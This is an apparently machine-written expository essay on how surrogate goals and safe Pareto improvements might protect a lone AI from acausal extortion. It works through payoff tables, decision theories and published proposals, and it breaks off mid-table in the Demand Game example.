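# Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements as defenses for an AI against acausal threats

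## Acausal threats and why a lone AI might face them

Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements are two proposals from bargaining theory for reducing the damage threats do. A surrogate goal is an added goal, worthless by an agent's original values, meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally cared about. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Researchers have mostly studied both for agents who can inspect one another or exchange signals. It is less clear whether they would help an AI against acausal threats, which come from agents it can never meet.

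An acausal threat is a policy of causing harm unless another agent complies, where the two agents can predict each other but never interact. The agent with the policy is the extortioner, and the AI it hopes to influence is the target. A lone AI, or singleton, has no rival of comparable power within its causal reach, meaning the part of the universe that it can affect or that can affect it. No neighbor is strong enough to threaten such an AI, and nobody farther away can get a message or a weapon to it, so one might expect it to be safe from extortion.

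A lone AI might still face threats because the universe is so large. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* argues that we probably live in a universe or multiverse so vast that we can observe and interact with very little of it, and that intelligent agents inhabit some of the rest. It also argues that an agent can be good at making decisions whatever its goals are, so a pure sadist could reason as well as anyone. The paper is about cooperation between such agents, but if they can act on predictions of one another for mutual benefit, it is hard to see what would rule out extortion by the same means, though it is quite uncertain whether any agent would find it worthwhile. A lone AI would be a somewhat attractive target because it controls everything in its region and so has a great deal to give.

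### From ordinary extortion to acausal threats

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats succeed, begins with an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Both would prefer the payment to the destruction, so their situation resembles a negotiation over a price. But trade leaves both parties better off than they would be by default, if each simply pursued their own interests, whereas Alice is threatening to make Bob worse off than that default unless he pays.

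Now suppose that nothing can travel between the two parties. The extortioner wants monuments of a certain kind to exist, no matter where, and the AI wants nobody anywhere to suffer. The extortioner models the AIs that might exist elsewhere and predicts what one of them would do if it came to believe in a threat. If compliance seems likely enough, the extortioner adopts a policy of creating suffering in its own region unless the AI builds the monuments. The AI infers the policy and the demand by reasoning about what other agents the universe contains and how they behave, then decides whether to build. The extortioner never sees that decision, so it inflicts the suffering if it predicts a refusal.

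The AI infers the threat without receiving a message, the extortioner predicts how the AI will respond, and neither ever finds out what the other did.

The friendly counterpart is acausal trade, in which each agent does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. According to *acausal trade*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, this works only between agents smart enough to predict each other. A forum question, *Is acausal extortion possible?*, describes the hostile version as one agent using a negative incentive to influence another agent that models it. The questioner thinks that humans could not take part in such dealings with a superintelligence because they lack the computing power. This is one person's opinion, but it fits the mechanism, because a threat can't influence a mind too weak to infer the extortioner's policy.

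### A running example

Some invented payoffs make the incentives easier to follow.

| Outcome | AI | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The AI concedes | −10 | +10 |
| The AI refuses and the extortioner carries out the threat | −100 | −2 |

The last row is an executed threat, which the extortioner carries out because the target did not comply. The extortioner loses 2 by executing it, since it could have used the resources for something it values.

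Let *p* be the probability that the AI concedes when threatened. The extortioner's expected payoff from threatening is 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 2, so it expects to gain only if *p* is greater than 1/6. The AI's expected payoff under threat is −10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 90*p* − 100. If the AI concedes half the time, the extortioner's expected payoff is +4 and the AI's is −55.

The threshold is low enough that an AI that refuses four times out of five is still marginally worth threatening, and it loses 82 on average. An AI that concedes nine times out of ten loses only 19, but the extortioner then expects to gain 8.8 and so has more reason to threaten. Yielding more readily reduces the AI's losses once a threat exists, but the AI's readiness to yield is also what makes the threat worth making.

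These payoffs favor extortion by design. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well only where the extortioner can gain much more than it risks (10 against 2 here), where the target would save little by refusing compared with what it could lose (10 against a further 90), and where the threat hurts the target far more than the extortioner (100 against 2). If the extortioner lost 10 instead of 2 by carrying out the threat, it would benefit from making threats only if the AI conceded more than half the time.

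### What has to be true for the threat to work

The extortioner and the AI must each predict the other well enough. An extortioner that cannot tell which AIs would concede risks threatening ones that would refuse, and an AI that cannot work out what the extortioner wants cannot comply. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious answer to who wins even when the agents can simulate each other completely. The target might refuse, and the extortioner, foreseeing this, would leave it alone. It seems equally plausible at first that the extortioner commits to following through and the target, foreseeing this, gives in. The essay also reports an argument that when abilities are unequal, the worse predictor has the advantage because it can make a commitment that the better predictor will see.

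The extortioner must also be willing to carry out the threat. Once the AI has refused, doing so would only lower the extortioner's payoff by 2, so the AI needs some reason to think that the extortioner would go ahead. Ordinary extortioners can show resolve by carrying out part of the threat, but this is impossible in acausal settings, where no one can watch. Yet *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post about agents who gain by binding themselves early, claims that credibility is easier to achieve in acausal settings because agents who can follow each other's reasoning cannot bluff. Both points seem right, depending on how well the AI can predict the extortioner. With a detailed model, the AI could tell whether the extortioner has bound itself, but with a rough model it could tell only that agents of that kind sometimes do.

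An acausal threat also requires that the extortioner value something the AI can do, even though it will never observe the result, and that the AI care about something in the extortioner's region. Oesterheld lists similar preconditions for cooperation. The agents must care about the state of the world and not only about their own acts or mental states, they must care about the regions where potential partners live, and others must be able to learn what they value. He points out that it is very difficult or impossible to benefit an agent in a part of the multiverse it does not care about. If one cannot benefit an agent there, one cannot harm it there either, so this condition seems to apply to threats too.

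An AI with purely local values, meaning that it cares only about what happens within its own causal reach, fails this last condition. Nothing the extortioner does in its own region counts as a loss to the AI, so the −100 in the table becomes 0. The AI would still lose 10 by conceding, so it refuses, and an extortioner that predicts this avoids its own loss of 2.

An AI may also care about distant events, but less than about nearby ones. Oesterheld notes that most people would rescue a child from a nearby pond but give little to help strangers far away. If the AI gives distant suffering less than a tenth of the weight assumed in the table, it loses less than 10 when a threat is carried out, so it does better to refuse even if the threat is certain to be carried out. An AI with impartial concern for all sentient beings is fully exposed to such threats. This is uncomfortable because many people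 would consider that concern a virtue in an AI.

Retaliation protects people from much ordinary extortion, but a lone AI would have trouble using it. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice threatens Bob with an attack that would cost her $500 to carry out. Bob may have a button that destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it when she attacks, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500. A lone AI cannot reach the extortioner, but it could threaten to spoil whatever the extortioner values in the AI's own region. That would be a second acausal threat, subject to all the same conditions, and it would add to the destruction if it failed to deter the extortioner.

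### How different decision theories respond

Whether the AI concedes depends partly on its decision theory, the rule by which it turns beliefs and goals into choices.

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause, and agents who follow it are easy victims of ordinary blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer who starts a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 each to herself and her victim, unless the victim wires her $1,000. Once the program is running, a causal agent pays, because it would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. This reasoning doesn't apply to an acausal threat, because nothing the AI does can affect a region outside its causal reach. Conceding would lose the AI 10 without causing the extortioner to show mercy, so a causal AI should refuse. However, the AI might suspect that it is itself a simulation the extortioner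 is running to make the prediction, in which case its choice would have effects in the extortioner's region. It might also change its decision theory. Oesterheld argues that causal agents would rewrite themselves to act like non-causal ones in some problems that involve predictors.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. Conceding does not cause the extortioner to hold back, but it is evidence that the extortioner predicted a concession and is holding back. An AI that is already certain of the threat therefore compares −10 with −100 and concedes. If it is still unsure, refusal may also be good news, because an extortioner who foresaw refusal would probably not have made the threat. A predictor can exploit this reasoning, as in a case called XOR blackmail. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory*, a homeowner has heard a rumor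 of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Paying cannot remove termites, but once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are none, so an evidential agent pays. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a related case, in which an AI that trades stocks sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. After receiving a predictor's message, it pays the predictor $100 million, although its expected loss beforehand was $0.6 million. Both cases show that predictors can exploit evidential agents, but neither predictor threatens harm, so the cases support the same conclusion about extortioners only by analogy.

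An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned particular facts, such as that someone is threatening it. An agent using functional decision theory, a closely related approach, considers what the world would look like if its decision procedure gave a different answer wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In the case of the secret, the blackmailer starts her program only if she predicts payment, so an agent disposed to refuse will rarely hear from her. The functional agent refuses even after receiving the letter. *Functional Decision Theory* calculates that if the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09 percent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Above an error rate of 0.1 percent, paying becomes the better policy. In the running example, conceding loses 10 and refusing loses 100 times the chance that the extortioner wrongly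 expects a concession, so refusing is better as long as that chance is below one in ten.

This last result assumes that the blackmailer examines the agent's policy first and chooses her own in response. If she has instead settled on threatening every AI of a certain type, whatever she predicts it will do, the AI loses 100 each time it refuses and 10 each time it concedes. Refusing is then worse, unless it deters enough other blackmailers to make up the difference. *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves open how attempts to bind oneself play out between updateless agents. It does suggest that such an agent may prefer a policy of never extorting anyone if its choice correlates strongly enough with the choices of others, because before learning its position it was as likely to be a victim as a perpetrator.

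### Commitment and logical time

Much therefore depends on who settles their policy first. A commitment is a step by which an agent gives up the option of departing from a policy later. *The Commitment Races problem* illustrates the advantage of committing first with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver notices in time and has not done the same. An AI could commit itself more thoroughly than any driver by altering its own code.

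For agents who never interact, "first" means earlier in logical time, the order in which agents learn about each other by reasoning, rather than earlier by the clock. The post explains that each agent learns about the others and makes choices along its own subjective timeline, and that an agent who cares only about consequences will yield to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose an extortioner commits itself a billion years after the AI comes into existence. If the AI works out that commitment before fixing its own policy, the extortioner is earlier in logical time, and the AI has to treat the commitment as given. If the AI fixes its policy beforehand and the extortioner takes that policy into account, the AI is earlier, even though the extortioner could draw on an extra billion years of thinking. Each side therefore has a motive to commit before it has thought for long,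 which leads to a commitment race.

### What a defense might achieve

Preventing threats, preventing concessions and limiting the harm of executed threats are different aims, and success at one can mean failure at another. To prevent threats, a defense must make the AI an unprofitable target. In the running example, an extortioner who responds to incentives must believe that the chance of concession is at most one in six. Preventing concessions saves the AI the 10 it would have handed over, but if an extortioner threatens anyway, the AI suffers the full harm of 100 when the threat is carried out. An AI that always conceded would never suffer an executed threat, but it would give extortioners the strongest incentive to threaten it.

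Limiting the harm means reducing the −100 loss when the AI refuses and the extortioner carries out the threat. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2018) suggests that agents add a "meaningless" surrogate goal to their utility function, the scale on which they rank outcomes, to avoid the worst results of executed threats. By that standard, a defense could succeed even if the AI received and refused as many threats as before.

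## Surrogate goals: giving threats a harmless target

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017 in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) independently considered giving an AI an extra goal as a decoy, though he expected the AI would want to delete it.

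Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice's utility function is U. She adds a term V, which is very negative if a sphere of platinum exactly 42.82 cm across exists and zero otherwise, so that she acts on U′ = U + V. If V has enough weight, Bob can pressure her by threatening to make the sphere. Baumann acknowledges that the surrogate goal does nothing to prevent Alice from paying. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes a platinum sphere and Alice stays alive.

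Alice keeps her original goal. In a comment under his post, Baumann guesses that adding a goal is safer than replacing one, because an agent that still cares about its life will react appropriately if someone threatens it by mistake.

Baumann wrote about agents who can interact, but a lone AI could try the same thing. Suppose the AI comes to want to prevent platinum spheres, wherever they are, as much as it wants to prevent the suffering in the running example. An extortioner that predicts this could adopt a policy of making a sphere, instead of creating suffering, in its own region if the AI doesn't build the monuments. The payoffs would be as follows.

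| Outcome | AI, by its original values | AI, with the surrogate goal | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI concedes | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| The AI refuses and the extortioner makes the sphere | 0 | −100 | −2 |

The extortioner loses 2 by creating the sphere, the same as by creating the suffering. If the AI still concedes half the time, the extortioner still expects to gain 4. The AI's expected loss by its original values falls from 55 to 5, because it loses 10 when it concedes and nothing when it refuses. By its new values it still expects to lose 55, so it has as much reason as before to take the threat seriously.

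### Responding to both threats alike

The AI would lose the benefit of the surrogate goal if it usually ignored threats to make spheres. Suppose it concedes to them only one time in ten. The extortioner then expects −0.8 from threatening to make a sphere but still expects +4 from threatening to create suffering, so it goes back to threatening suffering, and the AI's expected loss returns to 55.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) precisely defines the behavior that avoids this. In a surrogate threat, an extortioner claims that it will cause some outcome unless the target meets a demand. Causing that outcome would be bad for the extortioner but would not harm the target's original goal. The target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against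 the original goal that would be α times as bad for the extortioner to carry out. The agenda calls a policy simply "concession-equivalent" when α is very slightly more than 1.

The ratio matters because an extortioner with equally good options may choose either. At α = 1, the extortioner in the running example expects +4 from both threats, so it might still create suffering. If α is slightly above 1, the chance of a concession is the same but carrying out the surrogate threat is slightly less bad for the extortioner, so it prefers that threat.

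A larger α can compensate an extortioner for the risk that the AI doesn't care about the surrogate. Suppose α is 2, so that the AI responds to a surrogate threat that the extortioner would lose 1 by carrying out as it would to an original threat that the extortioner would lose 2 by carrying out. If the AI concedes half the time, the extortioner expects +4.5 from the surrogate threat and +4 from the original one. The AI still expects to lose only 5 by its original values. But the extortioner's smaller loss makes more targets worth threatening. It now expects a profit whenever the chance of a concession is above 1/11, rather than 1/6. An AI that concedes one time in ten therefore becomes barely worth threatening, and it expects to lose 1 where it used to lose nothing.

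*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests breaking the tie from the other side, by making the agent less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. If the AI concedes to those threats 45 percent of the time instead of 50, the extortioner expects +3.4 from them and +4 from the surrogate threat, so it prefers the surrogate threat. The paper notes that an extortioner may overlook the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and then the agent's behavior has changed for no benefit. In the running example, the AI's expected loss to such an extortioner would rise from 55 to 59.5.

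An agent can be concession-equivalent without acquiring a new preference. The agenda reserves the term "surrogate goal" for a change of preferences that makes the agent dislike some outcome for its own sake, but a rule about how to respond to threats would also work. Baumann makes a similar point about updateless agents. If the best policy for an agent with utility function U is to act like a maximizer of U + V whenever someone threatens V, an updateless agent will do that without needing to rewrite its goals.

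The AI can also adopt a surrogate goal without working out who would win a negotiation. Oesterheld and colleagues compare a surrogate goal with paying Alice, who makes the threats in their example, a fixed sum to leave the agent alone. Setting that sum would require estimating how she would have behaved without the payment. A surrogate goal only requires that the agent respond to the new threat as it would have responded to the old one. This would be a considerable advantage for a lone AI, which may have only a rough idea of who is threatening it.

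### What a surrogate goal is worth

Suppose the surrogate goal deflects every threat. Let *e* be the probability that an extortioner would otherwise have carried out a threat against the original goal, and let *H* be the harm this would have done. Let *R* be what the AI loses by conceding, and let *r* be the increase, if any, in the probability that it ends up conceding. By the AI's original values, the surrogate goal is worth

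*eH* − *rR*.

In the running example, *e* is 1/2, *H* is 100 and *r* is zero, so the surrogate goal reduces the AI's loss from 55 to 5 and is worth 50. If the goal also made the AI concede 60 percent of the time, it would be worth 49.

The formula gives zero when both sides predict perfectly and no extortioner carries out a threat. An extortioner that foresees refusal leaves the AI alone, and one that foresees a concession collects its 10 whichever goal it threatened. The surrogate goal therefore has no carried-out threats to make harmless. If it encourages more threats, *r* is positive and the AI is worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal.

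So the benefit depends on mistakes, or on extortioners that follow through even when they foresee a refusal. Suppose an AI never concedes, and an extortioner wrongly expects a concession 2 percent of the time. The AI's expected loss is 2 without a surrogate goal and zero with one. This may be the most plausible use for a surrogate goal in acausal settings. The AI can refuse every threat, whether against its surrogate goal or its original one, and still have some protection if an extortioner misjudges it.

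### Choosing something to care about

Baumann wants the surrogate goal to be as independent as possible of the original goal, so that an extortioner cannot easily harm both at once. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a threat to kill her would target both that goal and her original wish to stay alive, and she would be no safer than before.

An extortioner could threaten both goals, even if they are unrelated and the AI cares more about the surrogate, because it may want to make the largest threat it can. Suppose the extortioner in the running example threatens both suffering and a sphere, would lose 4 by carrying out the threat, and raises the chance of a concession from one half to three quarters. It then expects to gain 6.5. The AI expects to lose 32.5 by its original values, much more than if the extortioner had threatened only the sphere.

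Baumann's remedy is a surrogate goal that can be violated to different degrees. The AI could dislike platinum spheres in proportion to their size, with no upper limit, instead of just disliking that one exists. An extortioner that wants a stronger threat can then threaten to make a bigger sphere. If doubling the threat this way costs the same 4 and works equally well, the AI loses 7.5 by its original values instead of 32.5. However, the scale has to match the original goal fairly closely. If an extortioner could make enormous spheres with far fewer resources than it would need to create a comparable amount of suffering, the surrogate would give it a far stronger threat than it had before.

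The surrogate goal should also not interfere with the AI's other goals. An agent that changes its goals will usually do worse by its old ones, since it now spends effort on something it used to consider worthless. Baumann chose the platinum sphere because spheres of that exact size rarely occur unless someone makes one on purpose. He suggests making the object even rarer by specifying a particular temperature or a complex, irregular shape. Alice can then act as if she had never adopted the goal.

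Rarity is less helpful to an AI that cares about what happens everywhere. If the universe is as large as the argument for acausal threats assumes, it may contain many platinum spheres of the right size, some of them made by civilizations that have never considered threatening anyone. The AI can't reach them, but if it can make acausal trades, it might offer distant agents something valuable in return for making fewer spheres, which would be pure waste by its original values. A more complicated object would reduce this problem, but the more arbitrary the object, the harder it may be for a distant extortioner to guess what the AI has chosen.

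Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes a further tension between non-interference and credibility. People often infer an agent's values from its actions, so an agent that never devotes any resources to its surrogate goal gives them little reason to believe it has one.

### Goals that are active only under threat

Baumann considers it more elegant to make the surrogate goal dormant, so that it takes effect only when someone threatens the agent. Alice would then object only to platinum spheres that people make to carry out threats. This seems particularly suitable for a lone AI, because it could ignore every sphere that exists for some other reason.

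A dormant surrogate goal should become active only in response to threats, so the AI must be able to tell threats from offers of trade. Suppose a distant civilization makes spheres because it likes them, and offers to make fewer if the AI builds monuments. This is an offer of trade, and an AI whose surrogate goal is dormant should turn it down, since it has no use for fewer spheres. An extortioner that would make a sphere only because the AI refused to build monuments is making a threat, and the AI should respond as it would to a threat of suffering. In both cases the AI must choose between building monuments and letting someone make a sphere, so to tell them apart it has to know what the other party would have done with no hope of influencing it.

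That is harder than it may sound. The usual test is a comparison with what each party would do by default, and it doesn't always match people's judgments. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of an egoist who would ignore a stranger in an emergency. By that test, a law that punishes people for failing to help is technically extortion, though most people would consider it legitimate.

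An AI that misses a threat will leave its surrogate goal off and ignore the extortioner's spheres. If extortioners foresee this, they have reason to threaten the original goal instead. An AI that mistakes a trade for a threat may make concessions to prevent something that does it no harm. In ordinary dealings, it could ask questions or look at how the other party behaved before they met. A lone AI would have to rely entirely on its model of a distant agent, and it could never observe the detail it needs, which is what that agent would do if the AI were beyond its influence.

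If an AI could detect threats reliably, it might even choose a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by its original values. Baumann suggests picking an outcome close to ideal and making the AI want to prevent it, so that carrying out the threat would benefit the AI. In the running example, if the executed threat were worth +50 by the AI's original values, an AI that conceded half the time would gain 20 on average from being a target. But if the goal were active at the wrong time, the AI would work to prevent what it originally wanted. Baumann thinks this version is particularly brittle, and it would be a strange goal to give an AI that controls everything in its region.

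### Keeping threats equally attractive

A surrogate goal can also change how much extortioners stand to gain. Baumann calls it threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. He argues that it should be as close to neutral as possible.

The argument against a friendly surrogate is that it helps extortioners acquire resources and encourages them to make more threats. A hostile surrogate would lead to fewer threats, but Baumann worries that extortioners would lose by this and so might adopt a policy of punishing agents who adopt one. They would target the agent's original goal, because an agent deciding whether to adopt a surrogate doesn't yet care about the surrogate. A lone AI might face the same punishment from an extortioner that predicts its choice of goals and has resolved to create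 suffering if it chooses a hostile surrogate.

Baumann does not consider this argument conclusive. Firm commitments never to give in are also hostile to extortioners, and he allows that they might be valuable. He suggests that an agent might adopt a neutral surrogate goal first and consider hostile measures afterwards, so that any punishment for those measures would target the surrogate goal.

Neutrality is difficult to arrange because how hard a threat is to carry out depends on the circumstances. Platinum spheres could become easy to make if mining technology improves, or hard to make if people need all the platinum for something else, and one extortioner may find them much easier to make than another does. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to attack as the original goal does. He suggests that an agent could adopt a rule that assigns a suitable surrogate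 to each environment.

Oesterheld and colleagues use a surrogate that has this property almost by construction. In their example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business, and Bob instructs his AI agent to care just as much about her burning $100. The surrogate threat costs Alice the same as the original, whatever the price of advertising. A similar surrogate might work for a lone AI, which knows very little about conditions in the extortioner's region. If the extortioner would create suffering by running simulated minds on its computers, the AI could care equally about the extortioner running pointless arithmetic on the same computers for the same time. The two threats should take about the same resources to carry out wherever the extortioner is, but this surrogate wouldn't help if the extortioner would create suffering in some other way.

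Baumann also suggests an indirect surrogate goal, in which Alice cares about whatever surrogate she would choose if she could work out all the details. An AI could use this approach if it were unsure which surrogate would be neutral. But an extortioner cannot threaten a goal without knowing what it is, so one that could not work out the surrogate would probably threaten the original goal instead.

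### The price of private information

Even a well-chosen surrogate will not be exactly neutral for every extortioner, because each knows things about its own payoffs that the target does not. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this with a game. The target first decides whether to give in and transfer *R* to the extortioner. If the target refuses, the extortioner decides whether to carry out the threat, in which case the target loses *T* and the extortioner receives a payoff θ that only the extortioner knows. If θ were certain to be negative, the target could safely refuse, because the extortioner would never follow through. Since θ might be positive, perhaps because carrying out the threat improves the extortioner's reputation, the target gives in when *R* is less than *T* times the probability that θ is at least zero. An acausal extortioner has no audience and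 so gains no reputation, but it may still follow through because it bound itself in advance or enjoys carrying out threats.

Now let the target adopt a surrogate goal that the extortioner fully believes in. Carrying out a threat is worth θ_O to the extortioner if it attacks the original goal and θ_S if it attacks the surrogate, and it chooses whichever is higher. If *p* is the probability that it carries out the threat, the target gains

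*p* · *T* · P(θ_S > θ_O).

The last factor is the probability that the extortioner switches to the surrogate. The target can increase it by making the surrogate threat cheaper to carry out, but this also strengthens the extortioner's bargaining position. To measure this effect, Baumann assumes that the parties negotiate the size of the payment and reach the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains compared with failing to agree. If the threat would cost the extortioner *C* to carry out, the target pays *k*(*T* − *C*)/2, where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 for how credible the threat is. Every unit the extortioner saves on carrying out its threat therefore adds *k*/2 to the payment. Since the extortioner switches only when the surrogate threat is cheaper, the target's expected bargaining loss is *k*/2 times the average saving, where the saving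 is zero if the extortioner doesn't switch.

In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the surrogate threat is easier for the extortioner on average by an amount μ that the target chooses. The table applies his formulas to invented values, with *T* = 100, *k* = 1, and a 1 percent chance that the extortioner carries out its threat.

| Average saving for the extortioner (μ) | Chance that it switches to the surrogate | Target's gain | Target's bargaining loss |
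|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.98 | 1.50 |

The target loses something even at μ = 0, where the two threats are equally burdensome to the extortioner on average, because an extortioner with two options can pick whichever happens to be less burdensome. Baumann concludes that the target cannot both make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and keep a high probability that the extortioner switches. Without private information, a tiny concession would be enough to deflect every threat.

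If executed threats are as rare as in the table, the target should not make its surrogate much easier to attack than the original goal. If the chance of an executed threat were 50 percent, the gains would be fifty times as large, ranging from 25 to 49, while the bargaining losses would stay the same, and a generous surrogate would clearly be worthwhile. Baumann finds it plausible that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks when *T* is large, but he notes that for some values no surrogate goal is worth adopting.

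### When the extortioner is unsure

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, considers an extortioner that can only estimate how vulnerable each goal is. Vulnerability could include how much the target cares about the goal and the resources needed to attack it. The extortioner gains more from threatening a more vulnerable goal, though not necessarily in proportion. It threatens the surrogate only if it expects more utility from doing so than from threatening the original goal.

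If the extortioner's utility does rise in proportion to vulnerability, the surrogate only has to look slightly more vulnerable on average. If the extortioner gains little from extra vulnerability but stands to lose badly from a target that turns out not to care, the surrogate must look much more vulnerable. Baumann illustrates this with a utility of 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is the vulnerability, and with estimates that follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. The extortioner then chooses the surrogate only if

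μ_s − σ_s²/2 > μ_i − σ_i²/2,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, *s* stands for the surrogate and *i* for the initial goal.

Suppose the extortioner knows exactly how vulnerable the original goal is, so σ_i is zero. If σ_s is 1, the surrogate's average vulnerability must be more than 2.7 times the original goal's before the extortioner will switch. If σ_s is 2, it must be more than 54 times the original goal's. Baumann suspects that a target could influence mostly the average, not the spread, because the spread reflects the extortioner's ignorance. He is also unsure whether real extortioners have preferences of this form.

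An acausal extortioner might well be in this position. Many kinds of agents may dislike suffering, so the extortioner could be fairly confident that threats of suffering would influence an AI it will never meet, but have only a vague idea of how much that AI cares about platinum spheres or pointless arithmetic. The AI, in turn, has to guess the extortioner's costs. Both uncertainties would give the AI reason to choose a surrogate that is more attractive to threaten than its original goal, and so to concede more often or give up more when it does.

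## Safe Pareto improvements and which kinds one side can adopt alone

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A well-chosen surrogate goal comes close to being one, because the AI loses less when it refuses and the extortioner gets about what it would have anyway. Safe Pareto improvements, or SPIs, are a broader class of changes to how agents bargain, and many need both sides to cooperate.

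DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define an SPI as a transformation of strategies. Let *S* be a set of strategy profiles, where a profile lists what each party would originally do, and let *u*ᵢ(*s*) be party *i*'s payoff from the profile *s*. A transformation *f* replaces every profile in *S* with another one. It is an SPI if

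*u*ᵢ(*f*(*s*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*) for every party *i* and every profile *s* in *S*,

and at least one party does strictly better in at least one case.

The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every original profile, so nobody has to know which one the parties would have played. A deal in which the AI in the running example gives the extortioner 4 in return for making no threat is not safe, because its effect depends on how often the AI would otherwise have conceded. If the AI would have conceded half the time, the deal is a Pareto improvement, since the extortioner expected 4 anyway and the AI expected to lose 55. If the AI would have conceded nine times out of ten, the extortioner expected 8.8 and is worse off with the deal. If the AI would never have conceded, it gives up 4 to prevent a threat that was not worth making.

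The guarantee covers only the strategies in *S*. An extortioner might have resolved to create suffering if the AI ever changes how it responds to threats. If *S* includes that strategy and the extortioner follows it, a change the AI makes alone can leave the AI worse off, so the change is not an SPI.

### Delegates and altered games

SPIs come from a model in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), in which each player has a delegate, such as an employee or a piece of software, play for them. The players trust their delegates' judgment more than their own, and by default tell them to play the true game as well as they can. The players do not know what will happen then, and are unable or unwilling to put probabilities on it.

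Instead of the true game, the players can give their delegates an altered one, which forbids some actions and attaches different payoffs to the outcomes. The delegates try to do well by the altered payoffs, but the players still receive the true ones. Write Γ for the true game, Γˢ for the altered game, and Π(Γ) for whatever outcome the delegates reach in Γ. The altered game is an SPI if

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty,

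where *u* gives the true payoffs and the inequality holds for each player.

The players cannot predict either outcome, so they need another way to compare the two. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the delegates' play in one game relates to their play in another. The first is that delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing one from the game does not change how they play. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the others do. The second assumption is that, once dominated actions are set aside, delegates play games of the same structure alike. Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if relabeling actions and rescaling each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant) turns one game into the other.

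Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, apply the same reasoning to a third party who decides which game Alice and Bob will play. One option is a version of Chicken with an extra, dominated action. Another lacks that action, and each of its payoffs is twice the original plus four. Whatever Alice and Bob would do in the first version, the matching outcome in the second is better for both, so the third party can choose the second without guessing whether they would crash. An improvement is safe here if it holds for every way of playing that is consistent with the assumptions, so its safety depends on whether those assumptions are true.

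Both are open to question. People often choose between equivalent options by their labels, as when two strangers pick the same famous landmark as a meeting place. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should be part of the game's description. For an AI, the worry would be that a threat of suffering and a threat to make platinum spheres provoke different responses despite having the same payoffs on paper. A concession-equivalent policy rules this out by design, at least on the AI's side.

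Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the assumption about dominated actions fails if delegates can make further binding commitments. Extortion depends on that ability, because carrying out a threat after a refusal only leaves the extortioner worse off. The assumption can apply to extortion only if the "actions" are whole policies, such as threatening and then following through, that the extortioner commits to before the AI responds.

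### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same stretch of desert for its oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Country 1 / Country 2 | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
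| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. The delegates will therefore end up in the top left quarter of the table. If both demand the desert, they fight a war in which each country loses 3.

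Under the SPI, the delegates may not use armies and must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. The payoffs are as follows.

| Delegate 1 / Delegate 2 | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|
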